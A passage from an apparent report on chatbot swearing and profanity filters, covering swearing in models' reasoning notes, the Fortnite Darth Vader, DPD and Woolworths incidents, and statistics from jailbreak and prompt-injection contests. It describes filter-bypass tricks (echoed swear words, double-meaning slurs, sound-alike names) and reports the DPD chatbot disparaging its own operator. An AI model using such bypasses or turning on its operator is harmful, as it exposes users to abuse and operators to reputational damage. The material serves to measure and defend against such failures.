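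The scores are also averages over everything from political manipulation to optimism, so they are weak evidence about swearing, but one result is relevant to how models refuse to swear. Ahmed and colleagues used a version of OpenAI's spec that called for refusals of about a sentence, with no preaching. GPT models did well on this, while most others, including Claude, did poorly, often because they explained themselves at length. By OpenAI's standard, a chatbot that answers a request to say "damn" with a paragraph on respectful language has broken a rule.

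The models in the study are now old, and OpenAI removed GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. A month later, the company released its own test, Model Spec Evals, and reported that its models had improved broadly over time, though it said the comparison slightly favours newer models because it holds older ones to rules written after their release. Both sets of results suggest that models usually follow published rules but may break them in any single reply.

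### Swearing in the working notes

Many recent models write working notes, often called reasoning or chain of thought, before they answer or take the next step in a task. Most users never see these notes, which show how models write when they are not addressing anyone. In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Vals AI searched the notes for profanity.

Vals AI began with a single model from Thinking Machines. *Inkling 2 Small* (2026) found that the model swore almost only in long runs, where a run is one attempt at one task. The f-word appeared in none of the runs under 100 steps (turns by the model) and in 29 of the 370 runs of 500 steps or more. The model often used the word when it found its own mistake, such as a cleanup command that had been stopping its own jobs, but it also swore when it believed it had finally understood a task.

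Vals AI's *Who Else Gives a F*ck?* (2026) extended the search to 102 models and 200,353 runs on 21 benchmarks. Fourteen models swore at least once. MiMo V2.6 Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, swore most often, in 267 of its 3,247 runs (8.2%). Inkling 2 Small was second at 4.8%, and ten of the fourteen, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, swore in about 0.5% of their runs or fewer. MiMo's usual expression was "wtf", which it wrote 1,944 times. MiMo swore in 133 of its 198 runs on ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code.

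All fourteen models that swore came out on or after 16 July 2026. The 44 older models never swore in 60,949 runs, though 23 of them produced too little reasoning to draw much of a conclusion from. The other 21 had 38,080 runs in total. Even at 0.04%, the lowest rate among the models that swore, about 15 of those runs would have contained a swear word, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why none did.

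Newer models also write much longer notes, which gives them more opportunities to swear, but two comparisons suggest that length isn't the only reason they do. On the Terminal-Bench 4 benchmark, MiMo V2.6 Pro swore in 19 of 198 runs and its predecessor in none of 198. Ember-1, which the company Fireworks built from Kimi K3 and trained to reason in about 40% fewer tokens, swore in 1.8% of its runs, nearly four times K3's rate.

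Connor Frank, who wrote both reports, told The Economist that models swear "when stuck, and mostly to themselves". According to TechSpot, he doesn't fully understand why. His working theory is that makers now train models on harder tasks, which have more dead ends, and that frustrated language from pretraining resurfaces at those dead ends. The data fit this theory but don't test it. TechSpot also cites an earlier case, a December 2025 bug report in which Claude swore at a broken coding challenge and wrote that it had done everything it could.

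#### Swearing and failure

According to TechSpot, 12% of runs with swearing succeeded, compared with 39% of all runs. Part of that difference may come from the tasks, since much of the swearing occurred on long, difficult benchmarks where polite runs fail too. For Inkling 2 Small, 46 of the 48 graded runs with the f-word failed, but so did about 75% of all its graded runs.

Vals AI concluded that swearing doesn't predict failure in that model. It might be more exact to call swearing a poor warning sign. Runs with the f-word failed more often than average, but 96% of failed runs didn't contain the word.

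#### What the counts leave out

The search itself used a word list and had the usual weaknesses. Vals AI had to make exceptions for a programming language and a gene whose names contain the f-word. The search also left out masked spellings such as "F*CK", which Inkling 2 Small wrote 787 times in one run, while writing the plain word only five times. The model masked the word in notes that no filter was checking, presumably because people often write it that way.

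The tests also covered only agents working through tasks without a customer, so they don't show how often the same models would swear in a chat with one. Vals AI read only each model's first pass on the 14 benchmarks outside the main public set, most of which are private. It published only counts for these benchmarks, so outsiders can't check the context of the swear words.

#### Why the answers stayed clean

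Vals AI searched both the models' notes and their messages. In the 33 graded runs where a model other than Inkling 2 Small wrote the f-word, the word never appeared in a message. Wilton says that no swearing of any kind reached users, while Frank is a little more cautious and qualifies the claim with "mostly."

The split fits the earlier account of training. Makers reward a reply partly for its tone, but they may reward working notes mainly for leading to a correct result. Such training would teach a model not to swear in messages to people but would do much less to discourage swearing elsewhere. OpenAI expects something similar of its own models. According to the Model Spec, the company hides their notes partly because these may contain material that breaks its rules.

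Swearing in hidden notes is not a bypass under the test of whose rule was broken, because users don't see the text and the operator has usually set no rule for it. That changes if a product displays the notes, as some do to show customers that the chatbot is working. A shop that checks only the finished reply could then show a customer several lines of "wtf" above a polite message.

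## How a failure is found, shared and patched

A chatbot that swears in a private chat embarrasses its operator only if somebody posts the conversation. Thousands of people may then try the same thing while the operator rushes to stop it. When their chatbots' swearing became public, Epic Games patched its AI Darth Vader and kept it running, while the delivery company DPD switched off the part of its chatbot that had failed.

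### From one clip to thousands of attempts

The cycle usually starts when a user finds a gap in the filter, sometimes by accident, and posts a clip or a screenshot. Other users copy the request and try variations on it. The operator, who may have learned of the gap from the same clip, patches it. Some users then look for another gap.

Sharing matters so much because using a gap is far easier than finding one. If a million people play a game in a day and one in 100,000 finds a particular gap alone, ten players will hear the character swear. If one of them posts a clip, 20,000 others repeat the request, and it works half the time, another 10,000 players will hear it.

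People who copy a request also find new gaps, because they rarely repeat it exactly. They change the swear word, reword the question or misremember the clip. If the operator blocks the original request but one variation in 200 still works, another 20,000 attempts will produce about 100 successes, and any of those players could post a new clip.

The fastest patches are narrow, such as adding a word to a list or a sentence to the system prompt. They stop exact copies and cause few false alarms, but they don't change the behaviour that produced the word. If a character repeats whatever insult a player uses, it can still repeat the others after one is blocked. Changing that behaviour affects many more replies, so the operator needs to test the change first, while the clip keeps spreading. A sensible operator might release the narrow patch at once and work on the broader one afterwards.

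### Darth Vader's first morning

Epic released its AI Vader on Friday 16 May 2025. Players who defeated him could recruit him to their squad and talk to him through a microphone. According to Kotaku, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated his replies, and a model from the voice company ElevenLabs turned them into speech in a copy of the late James Earl Jones's voice. Jones's family had approved the use of his voice.

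Three layers were meant to keep Vader polite: the Gemini model with its adjustable safety settings, Epic's system instructions, and Epic's own filters. A Fortnite leaker called Hypex posted what seem to be some of the instructions. GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* (2025) quotes one requiring Vader to "never say or repeat any offensive word".

PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader and—surprise—players immediately tricked him* (2025) gives the main events of the morning in US Eastern time.

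| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 7:00 am | Vader went live |
| By 8:30 am | A clip of him using the f-word was circulating on X |
| About 9:10 am | Another player's clip showed him using an anti-gay slur |
| 11:19 am | Epic announced a hotfix, a small correction to a live product outside the normal release schedule |

In the first clip, a streamer called Loserfruit uses "freaking" and the f-word in a question to Vader about some food. Vader repeats both words and adds, "such vulgarity does not become you." A model that has learned to disapprove of swearing can easily quote a swear word while scolding someone for it, so an instruction needs to forbid repeating the word as well as using it. Epic's instruction apparently did, but the model repeated the words anyway.

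Epic's filters should then have stopped the reply, but the company said the filters had missed one variation of an expletive. If they matched only whole words and listed just the plain f-word, they would have let its "-ing" form through. This is only a guess, and omitting such a common form would have been a surprising oversight.

Epic told a Kotaku reporter that it had pushed the hotfix "within 30 minutes of this happening in-game". The clip was circulating by 8:30, so the hotfix should have been live by about 9:00, more than two hours before Epic announced it and before the second clip appeared. The player could have recorded the second clip earlier, but if it was recorded after the hotfix, Epic's filters let through something worse than the f-word after Epic had fixed the f-word.

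Vader mentions "the lexicon of carcinogens" in the second clip, so PC Gamer inferred that the player had asked him for British slang for cigarettes. One such word is also a slur against gay men. GamesRadar+ could not tell whether somebody had edited the clip, but a reply from the official Fortnite account suggests that it was genuine. The account said that Vader had been answering a prompt about "carcinogens" and that Epic had hotfixed this response too.

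Kotaku reported that players kept finding other ways past Vader's safeguards after Epic had dealt with the expletives, and PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) also mentions racist slurs. Taylor-Hill wrote in *Epic is Rushing To Patch AI Darth Vader Slurs in Fortnite* that Epic was fixing the slips quickly but finding it tricky to keep up. Players who tried too often lost Vader, and Epic told Game File that they could not recruit him again in that session. This slowed persistent players but didn't stop others from trying.

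### Which layer could have caught each slip

Only Epic knows exactly how its filters worked. Except for Epic's account of the missed expletive, the explanations and remedies in this table are inferences from how each kind of filter works.

| Slip | Why it probably got through | What could have caught it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The f-word | The model repeated the player's word, and the filters missed that form of it | A word list with more forms of the word, applied to the reply |
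| The anti-gay slur | The word has a harmless meaning in British English | A word list that blocks the word in every sense |
| A joke name that sounds obscene | The spelling is harmless | A filter that compares sounds |
| Talk about romantic partners | It contained no forbidden word | A classifier, or a model that reads a written policy |
| A dismissive remark about Pride Month | It contained no forbidden word | The same, but less reliably |

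Checking the player's words could also have prevented the first slip. If Epic had removed the f-word from the question before Gemini processed it, Vader would have had nothing to repeat. Refusing the question would have worked too, but people swear a lot in the middle of a fight, and a companion who stopped answering each time would be dull.

For the slur, a simple word list may be better than a more advanced filter. A classifier that takes account of meaning might classify the word as a reference to tobacco and let Vader's reply through. A word list would block the word in every sense. That would be a bad choice for a British newsagent's chatbot, but Vader has no need to discuss cigarettes, so Epic would have lost almost nothing by using one.

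The last two slips are harder to patch. Vader's leaked instructions were to avoid romance, but GamesRadar+ reports that Loserfruit got him to discuss romantic partners. In another exchange, Vader called Pride Month "a fleeting celebration of identity" and told the player to cling to their delusions. Villains are expected to talk roughly like that, and a filter strict enough to block those remarks might also stop him from sneering at the player's aim.

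Players also posted many lines that probably broke no rule. Vader asked whether skibidi toilets, from a surreal online video series, were a new form of Rebel Alliance. He also told a player that the Force was a better ally than a Jeep. Game File suggested that people testing what Vader would say might be good marketing for Fortnite, though it also saw a risk to any promises Epic had made to advertisers.

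### When the words are spoken

PC Gamer also saw evidence that an old prank could work on Vader, in which someone gives a name that looks ordinary but sounds obscene when read aloud. A mild example is "Helen Back", which sounds like "hell and back". If a player gives that name and Vader greets him by it, a filter that checks the text finds two harmless words. The swear word is heard only when the name is spoken, partly because the breaks between words are less clear in speech than in writing.

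A filter that compares sounds would catch "Helen Back" but raise more false alarms. Two words may sound the same in one accent and different in another, so the filter would have to match the pronunciation of the voice that reads the reply. Developers could also run speech recognition on the finished audio and check the transcript, but speech recognition favours likely spellings, so it might write "Helen Back" again. Adding known joke names to the word list takes little work and would stop the most familiar ones.

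Speech makes some tricks less useful. A reader recognises "d4mn" at once, but a speech synthesiser may pronounce the "4" as a number. Many disguised spellings that get past a word list would come out as nonsense.

Speech is harder to take back than text, however. When ChatGPT reached a blocked name such as "David Mayer", it could erase the half-written answer from the screen, but a game can't erase a swear word the player has already heard. The operator therefore has to check the text before sending it to the speech synthesiser, and waiting for a complete sentence or reply adds a delay, which matters in a game. *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (Epic Games, 2026) acknowledged that the language model was still responding too slowly when Epic released a test version of its newer AI characters.

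### Epic's AI characters since Vader

In June 2025, Epic executive Saxs Persson told The Verge that Vader's swearing had been a "learning experience". Peters reports in *A lot more AI characters are coming to Fortnite* that Epic had by then built several layers of safety checks and planned to give the same tools to people who make their own Fortnite games. "We do our best job on day one," Persson said, but he thought having fixes ready as fast as possible was more important.

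That is a reasonable policy for swearing, where a 30-minute fix prevents most of the repeats. It works less well for slurs, because the first few players may have heard or posted something hurtful before the fix. The policy also depends on somebody noticing the failure. Epic heard about Loserfruit's quickly because she had a large audience, but a failure on a little-known island might go unnoticed for weeks.

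Kotaku reported that Epic planned to give creators AI characters in the last quarter of 2025, but Epic did not release a test version until 16 April 2026. Creators could try this version but not publish with it. Epic Games' *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026) announced that the restriction would end on 30 July, and Epic Games' *Fortnite Ecosystem v41.30* confirmed that it had. Creators had about three and a half months to experiment before the public could talk to their characters. It is unclear whether Epic delayed the feature because of Vader.

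Giving creators the feature means that they can cause failures too, by writing a character who is meant to swear, whereas a player has to coax a character into it. Epic Games added a rule against designing a character to bypass its content restrictions, with penalties up to an account ban. It also locked some of its own characters so that creators can't edit their personalities. Its documentation lists 17 of them, including the talking banana Peely. Creators can't use AI conversations at all on islands built around outside brands, so for now another film villain can't be made to swear there.

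The test version used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but Epic Games says in its current documentation that it now runs its own copies of the language models. ElevenLabs still supplies the voices. Running the models itself should let Epic decide when to change them, and therefore when to test them again. Each character's memory also clears after every round, which limits how much a long conversation can make the character misbehave, though Epic doesn't describe this as a safety measure.

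When players report a character for saying something wrong, Epic receives a text log of the conversation and uses it to improve the safeguards. This should work well for ordinary swear words but less well for sound-alikes. The log would show a polite greeting to "Helen Back", and a reviewer might have to read the name aloud to notice the problem. Players who set out to make a character swear also have little reason to report it.

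### DPD and the system update

In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, asked DPD's chatbot about a missing parcel. It could not find the parcel or put him through to a person, according to *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). Beauchamp asked it for a joke, which it told, and then for a poem. The poem described a chatbot named DPD that was useless at providing help, and ended with DPD shutting down while everyone rejoiced. His request had been quite vague. "I just said about a chatbot and then this amazing poem came forth," he said in IBTimes UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears*.

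He also asked it to swear. The chatbot replied that it wasn't allowed to, but when he pressed it, it swore and said it would be "as helpful as possible, even if it means swearing". Its first reply suggests that DPD had told it not to swear, but this is weak evidence, since models sometimes cite rules they were never given.

When a user asked the chatbot to recommend better delivery firms and exaggerate its hatred of DPD, it called DPD "the worst delivery firm in the world". A profanity filter would have caught the swearing but not this remark or the poem. To block those, DPD would have needed a separate rule against disparaging the company and a filter that could apply it.

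Beauchamp posted screenshots on 18 January, and the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer* reports that one post had 800,000 views within 24 hours. DPD said an error had occurred after a system update the day before and that it had immediately disabled the "AI element" of the chat. Silicon UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears At Customer* (2024) says the AI element was only part of the chatbot. So it may still have been off when Quiroz-Gutierrez found the chatbot apparently back online on Monday 22 January.

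DPD had less to lose than Epic by switching off its AI. Customers could still reach human staff by telephone or WhatsApp, whereas talking to Vader was the attraction Epic had advertised. DPD also didn't need to understand the fault before switching the AI off.

#### Testing again after every change

DPD did not say what the update had changed. The update could have replaced the model, removed a line from the system prompt, turned off a filter, or altered the software that connects them. Any of these changes could make a chatbot swear, and a test run the week before the update would not reveal the problem, because it tested the earlier version of the system.

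Software companies deal with this through regression testing, which means running a fixed set of tests after every change to check that what used to work still does. DPD's tests could have included Beauchamp's requests for a joke, a critical poem and a swear word, which are among the first things a bored customer would try. The company would have had to run each test several times, since a model may refuse a request nine times before complying. It would also have had to test the whole product, including the filters, because a model that behaves well alone can fail after somebody disconnects a filter.

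The update may not explain everything. DPD said it had used AI in the chat successfully "for a number of years", but that shows only that no earlier failure had become well known. Perhaps nobody had asked the chatbot to swear before, or nobody had posted the result. The University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026) instead attributes the incident to inadequate oversight. Both explanations could be true, since good oversight would have included testing the update before customers used it.

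### An old script at Woolworths

The University of Sydney article is mainly about a more recent case. In early 2026, customers of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths noticed that the chain's AI assistant, Olive, was talking about its mother. Olive runs on a large language model, so people could easily assume the model had made this up.

Comments from Woolworths suggest that the remarks came from scripts people had written years earlier for an older kind of chatbot. When a customer typed something that looked like a date of birth, the system matched it to one of these scripts and returned a "fun fact". Woolworths deleted the scripts after customers complained.

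Nobody had bypassed a filter, and there was little reason for a filter to block a mention of somebody's mother. But the case shows why an operator should find out which part of the system produced a reply before trying to fix it. Rewriting Olive's system prompt probably wouldn't have helped, because the model hadn't written the text. Deleting a script also removes the problem completely, whereas a language model can always generate the same content in different words.

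### Comparing the fixes

The table adds the Virgin Money chatbot, which objected to a customer's use of the word "virgin".

| Case | Likely cause | Time to fix | Fix | Main harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vader's f-word | A repeated word that the filters missed | 30 minutes, according to Epic | Narrow patch | Bad language in a game children play |
| Vader's slur | A word with two meanings | Same day | Narrow patch | Insult to gay people |
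| DPD | A system update, according to DPD | About a day | AI part switched off | Damage to the company's reputation |
| Virgin Money | A filter that objected to the bank's own name | Unknown | Chatbot removed | A customer scolded for an ordinary question |
| Woolworths | Old scripts left in the system | Unknown | Scripts deleted | Confused customers |

The speed of a fix is a poor guide to how serious the failure was. Epic took only half an hour to fix Vader's use of the f-word because it could leave the rest of the character unchanged. Virgin Money's failure was much milder, but the bank took its chatbot down, and Fortune (2025) reports that the bank had already scheduled improvements to the chatbot. A company has little reason to repair a chatbot it plans to replace soon.

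Vader's slur probably did the most harm to people, though it came from the same weaknesses as his swearing. Epic required children to get a parent's permission to talk to Vader, but without it they could presumably still watch the clip or hear him answer a teammate.

DPD's failure mostly harmed DPD. Beauchamp enjoyed his ten minutes with the chatbot, and the worst part for him was that he still had no parcel. TechInformed quotes an ITV interview in which he later said the parcel had gone back to the sender. Switching off the AI stopped the swearing but didn't make the remaining chatbot any better at finding parcels.

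### Why the famous cases are funny ones

All of these cases became public because somebody found them worth sharing. Darth Vader swearing is funny, and so is a bank's chatbot objecting to the bank's own name. A clip of Vader declining to swear would have attracted far less interest. *Darth Vader Ai Fortnite*, a meme wiki page and so a rough guide at best, says that the clip of Vader's f-word had 10,000 likes before Hypex reposted it and 38,000 afterwards.

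Databases of AI failures do not correct for this, because they rely heavily on the press. The AI Incident Database's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer* (2024) reproduces the BBC's story and headline. The OECD's *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024) gives an AI-written summary of the same events and classes them as harm to the company's reputation. Someone counting entries in both databases could include one conversation twice and would miss any failure that no journalist had covered.

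A person who has seen only the clips will overestimate how often a chatbot swears in ordinary conversation, because the clips leave out the times the filter worked. But the clips can also make filters look better than they are, because they leave out failures that were dull, that happened in a language few journalists read, or that the user wanted to keep quiet. Someone who uses a chatbot to write abuse aimed at a real person, for example, has good reason not to post a screenshot.

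Companies also select their evidence. At an event in June 2025, Epic and Disney presented Vader as an example of responsible use of new technology and showed entertaining clips of him. Kotaku noted that they had left out the swearing and the slur.

An operator could measure how often its filter fails by recording every attempt, including the blocked ones, but it would have to keep private conversations, some of them with children. Epic says it stores transcripts of conversations with its AI characters only when a player reports one, so it has no complete record.

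## How to measure whether a filter works

Epic had three layers of protection around its AI Darth Vader, and the character still swore within 90 minutes of going live. Knowing that a filter exists therefore doesn't help much in judging how well it works, and four numbers are more useful. The table shows these numbers for the furniture shop, calculated from invented figures.

| Measure | What it counts | The shop's result |
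| --- | --- | --- |
| Miss rate per attempt | The share of attempts to get forbidden text that succeed | 20 of 2,000 requests for a "damn" get one, or 1% |
| Success of a persistent user | The chance of at least one success in a given number of attempts | 63% for a customer who tries 100 times |
| Failures across all users | Everybody's attempts multiplied by the miss rate | 5,000 attempts a month × 1% = 50 |
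| False-alarm rate | The share of acceptable text that the filter blocks | 30 of 3,000 ordinary replies, or 1% |

The miss rate per attempt measures the whole chatbot, not one filter. Suppose the model refuses nine out of ten requests for swearing, and an output filter catches nine out of ten of the replies that contain it. The filter misses 10% of the forbidden replies, but only 1% of attempts succeed, so a company could truthfully advertise either number.

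Because moving a classifier's threshold usually trades misses for false alarms, neither rate means much without the other.

### One person, many attempts

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p. If attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

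1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past the filter, a user who makes 100 attempts has a 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Users average one success per 100 attempts, but some succeed two or three times and about 37% never do.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
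| 1 in 100 | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

The same formula applies to customers who never try to make the chatbot swear. If the filter wrongly blocks 2% of replies, a customer has a 33% chance of having at least one good answer blocked in a chat with 20 replies.

Repetition also matters in practice. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers generated 100 answers to each of 50 requests that a model was supposed to refuse, without adding any trick to the requests. When they read the answers by hand, they found at least one real success for about 42% of the requests. An automatic check that looked only for refusal phrases put the figure at 100%, because every request had at least one answer without such a phrase. Some of those answers were incoherent text containing words from the request.

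### Rare failures among many users

OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* of September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in a thousand tries once a week to make ChatGPT write something it shouldn't, and that one attempt in 100,000 succeeds.

1,200,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,200,000 attempts a week

1,200,000 × 1/100,000 = 12 failures a week

A person who tried every week for a year would have about a 0.05% chance of getting past the filter, so it would seem perfect to nearly everyone who tested it. The public could still see a new screenshot of a failure most days. A shop with the same filter and 5,000 attempts a year would expect one failure in 20 years. Counting embarrassing screenshots is therefore a poor way to compare two companies' filters, because the bigger company will have more screenshots even if its filter is just as good.

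### Why real attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Suppose users have 100 different requests, one that always works and 99 that never do. The average success rate is 1%, as before. A user who picks one request at random and repeats it 100 times has a 1% chance of success, while a user who tries all 100 is certain to succeed. A persistent user's chance of success can therefore be almost anything for the same miss rate.

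*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found a less extreme version of this in real models. The formula held for each request, but for most models the average success rate across requests rose more slowly with repeated attempts than it would if every request had the same chance of working. Some requests had such a small chance of working that even many attempts rarely helped.

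People also learn from failed attempts and from each other. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, measured this in Tensor Trust, an online game from 2023 and 2024. Each player wrote instructions telling a language model to guard a virtual bank account, and others tried to make the model answer "access granted". Players attacked one another 415,644 times, and 7.9% of the attacks succeeded. They could also read every attack on their own account.

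When an attack beat a player, that player used it against somebody else within a week 10.0% of the time, compared with 0.03% for similar attacks that were circulating at the time but had not reached the player. Most of the copying happened within a day. Of the successful attacks that Chen and colleagues traced, 23.2% were texts that the attacker had already received from another player.

Defenders also learned from break-ins. When players returned within a week of one, they changed their defence 78% of the time, and similar attacks then became 24.5 percentage points less successful against them, relative to other players. An attempt's chance of success therefore rises as a trick spreads and falls when somebody patches it, so an operator's miss rate from March may be badly wrong by April, in either direction.

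### What happens when layers share a weakness

Suppose a chatbot has three filters and each misses 10% of forbidden text. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

If the same text gets past all three, the share is 10%, and the second and third filters add nothing. This could happen with three word lists from different suppliers if none of them matches "d4mn".

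Combining filters helps much less if they share even a small weakness. Suppose three filters each miss 10% of forbidden texts. If their misses were independent, 0.1% of those texts would get past all three. But if 2% of the texts always get past every filter, and the filters miss the rest independently, the total is about 2.05%, roughly twenty times as many.

To tell which case applies, an operator has to send the same texts to every filter and count how many pass them all. The filters' individual miss rates aren't enough. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *Gandalf the Red*, using prompts from Gandalf, a public game run by the security company Lakera. Players try to get a chatbot to reveal a secret password, which works much like a forbidden word. The game records a success when the player types in the password.

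The experiment ran in October and November 2024, with 15,448 players and 279,675 prompts. The researchers assigned players at random to one of three OpenAI models and one of three tasks. This table gives the results for GPT-4 as a general assistant.

| Defence | Players who succeeded | Average prompts they needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 89% | 1.4 |
| Short instruction to keep the secret | 80% | 4.7 |
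| Short instruction and a check for listed words | 57% | 16.4 |
| Short instruction and a second model as checker | 61% | 13.9 |
| Long, detailed instruction | 7% | 33.9 |
| Long instruction and both checks | 22% | 86.6 |

Players could try the combined defence in the last row only after beating all the others, so it faced the most skilled and stubborn people in the game. This probably explains why it did worse than the long instruction alone, even though it added two checks. Players also needed far more prompts to beat it.

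Pfister and colleagues also report that 2.9% of players beat the combined defence in this task, counting all three models. That figure matches the number who beat it divided by the number who had passed every earlier level, so the denominator may include people who reached the last level but didn't try it.

To see whether the defences overlapped, the researchers sent the same attacks to the word check, the second model and the long instruction. Only 14.5% of the attacks were blocked by all three, so the defences often caught different attacks, and combining them was worthwhile. But the second model was a weaker check than the researchers expected. One reason they give is that it was the same model as the chatbot, so an attack that worked on one was likely to work on the other.

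They also tested a limit on repeated attempts. Ending a session after the combined defence flagged three prompts would have stopped 75% of the attacks that got past every individual defence. Such a limit, like Darth Vader leaving a player's squad, gives a user fewer attempts but doesn't make any single attempt less likely to succeed.

Extra layers can add false alarms, and how many depends on who is using the chatbot. With GPT-4, the combined defence refused 1.9% of about 1,000 ordinary requests, but 26% of a small set of harmless requests that the researchers wrote to look suspicious, such as questions about spelling, ciphers and password safety. Instructions to keep the secret also made ordinary answers shorter, which a false-alarm rate doesn't measure because it counts only refusals.

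### What a clean test proves

Suppose the shop's testers make 300 independent attempts to get a "damn" and none succeeds. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, and at any higher miss rate it would be smaller. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is therefore about 1%. When no attempt succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this bound.

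The bound is weak for a large product. In the ChatGPT example, a 1% miss rate would mean 12,000 failures a week instead of 12, and a test of 300 attempts with no failures can't rule that out. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 attempts without a failure.

The results from Gandalf include two zeros that look alike but mean different things. GPT-4o-mini with the short instruction refused none of the ordinary requests and none of the suspicious-looking ones. The researchers put the upper bound at 0.37% for the ordinary requests, because they had tested about 1,000, and at 6.06% for the others, because they had tested about 60. (They used a slightly stricter method than dividing 3 by the number of requests.)

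Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of drug studies, warns against concluding from "zero events detected" that a drug doesn't cause a suspected side effect. It advises asking how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. For a profanity filter, how thoroughly testers look depends on how they recognise a failure. A script that searches replies only for "damn" will count a reply containing "d4mn" as clean.

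The bound also covers only attempts like those in the test. Three hundred polite requests in English don't show how the filter handles requests in Welsh or a two-hour pirate story. If the testers sent three requests 100 times each, the results mostly show how the filter handles those three.

### Results from organised tests

Public contests offer much larger samples. The security company Gray Swan ran one with a prize pool of $171,800 from 8 March to 6 April 2025, supported by the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break rules in 44 simulated products. The forbidden behaviour included writing prohibited content, leaking private data and making unauthorised purchases. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded.

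| What the rate counts | Successes |
| --- | --- |
| Attempts | About 3.4% |
| Sessions | 12.7% |
| Sessions in which people attacked only through the chat | 5.7% |
| Forbidden behaviours that people got from each model at least once | 100% |

All four rates come from the same contest, so a company could cite the first to show that its models hold up well, while a critic could cite the last to show that they always fail. The third row is the closest match for someone asking a chatbot to swear, because the overall session rate also includes attacks hidden in documents or other material the model reads.

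After the contest, the researchers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some not in the contest. A single query produced between 20% and 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model. With ten queries, the figure was close to 100% for most models. These rates are much higher than the contest's 3.4% because the researchers started with attacks already known to work. An operator should expect something similar once users have shared a successful request.

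A later Gray Swan contest tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, against instructions hidden in the material they read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports 464 participants, 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. Participants could practise before submitting, so the success rate is 3.2% if every chat is counted and 12.8% if only submissions are. A summary by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, refers to more than 250,000 "attack attempts", which fits the number of chats. The contest used different tasks from the previous year's, so the similarity between the 3.2% and that year's 3.4% doesn't show that models had failed to improve.

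Other contests count people instead of attempts. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day competition in September 2025 with 217 active participants. About 98% solved the first task, but only about 34% solved the last, which had several layers of defence. The success rate was 82.5% for tasks that involved manipulating what the model wrote, which is more like getting a chatbot to swear, and 74.6% for tasks that involved extracting data.

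Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, invited its testers instead. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), more than 80 experts nominated by institutes in 14 countries met in January 2026. They had three hours to get hidden strings out of simulated chatbots, in English and in one regional language per country. The report sorts their attempts into four kinds, with success rates ranging from 22% to 48% in English and from 26% to 59% in the regional languages. The regional rate was higher for three of the four kinds.

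These rates are far higher than Gray Swan's, but some of the chatbots were deliberately easy targets. One was told that security was not a concern and that it could completely trust its user. The results are therefore more useful for comparing languages than for estimating how often a real product fails.

IMDA also found that identical prompts sometimes worked and sometimes didn't, and it warns developers not to treat a single refusal as evidence of security. In its most striking example, a tester asked the same harmless-sounding question in two languages and needed 58 attempts to get the hidden string in English but only one in Khmer. One success on the first try is weak evidence, though, because a request that works one time in ten will succeed on the first try for one user in ten, and IMDA had many pairs of attempts to choose from.

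### How invited testers differ from players

Organisers choose invited testers, train them and tell them what to try. IMDA gave its experts a training session, let them practise on Gandalf, and banned them from working together or making huge numbers of guesses. The ban on working together brings their attempts closer to being independent, as the formulas assume, but it also makes the testers less like the public, who share whatever works.

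Instructions also change what people test. For *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) paid 225 testers to hold 8,360 conversations with a Google model, each aimed at a particular rule. They compared samples of these conversations with ones that ordinary users had flagged for a model's bad behavior. Gender and racial bias was the main subject of about a quarter of the testers' conversations and 2% of the users'. Requests for advice and recommendations made up about 1% of the testers' conversations and 30% of the users'.

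Google told people to look for bias, which made sense because that was what it wanted to learn about. But a failure rate from such a test doesn't measure how often ordinary users see a failure.

Players volunteer, and they stop when they are bored. Gandalf counts a player who gives up after two prompts as a success for the defence, the same as one who fails after 200. Players also tend to return to the same few weaknesses. Weidinger and colleagues warn that this happens in any open-ended test, especially when organisers reward failures that are easy to find.

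Players probably give a better idea than invited testers of how well a swearing filter will hold up, because the people who attack one in practice also do it for fun. Invited testers are better for checking languages and subjects that players ignore. A company can use both, as Anthropic did when it followed tests by invited experts with a public trial.

### What a claim of robustness should state

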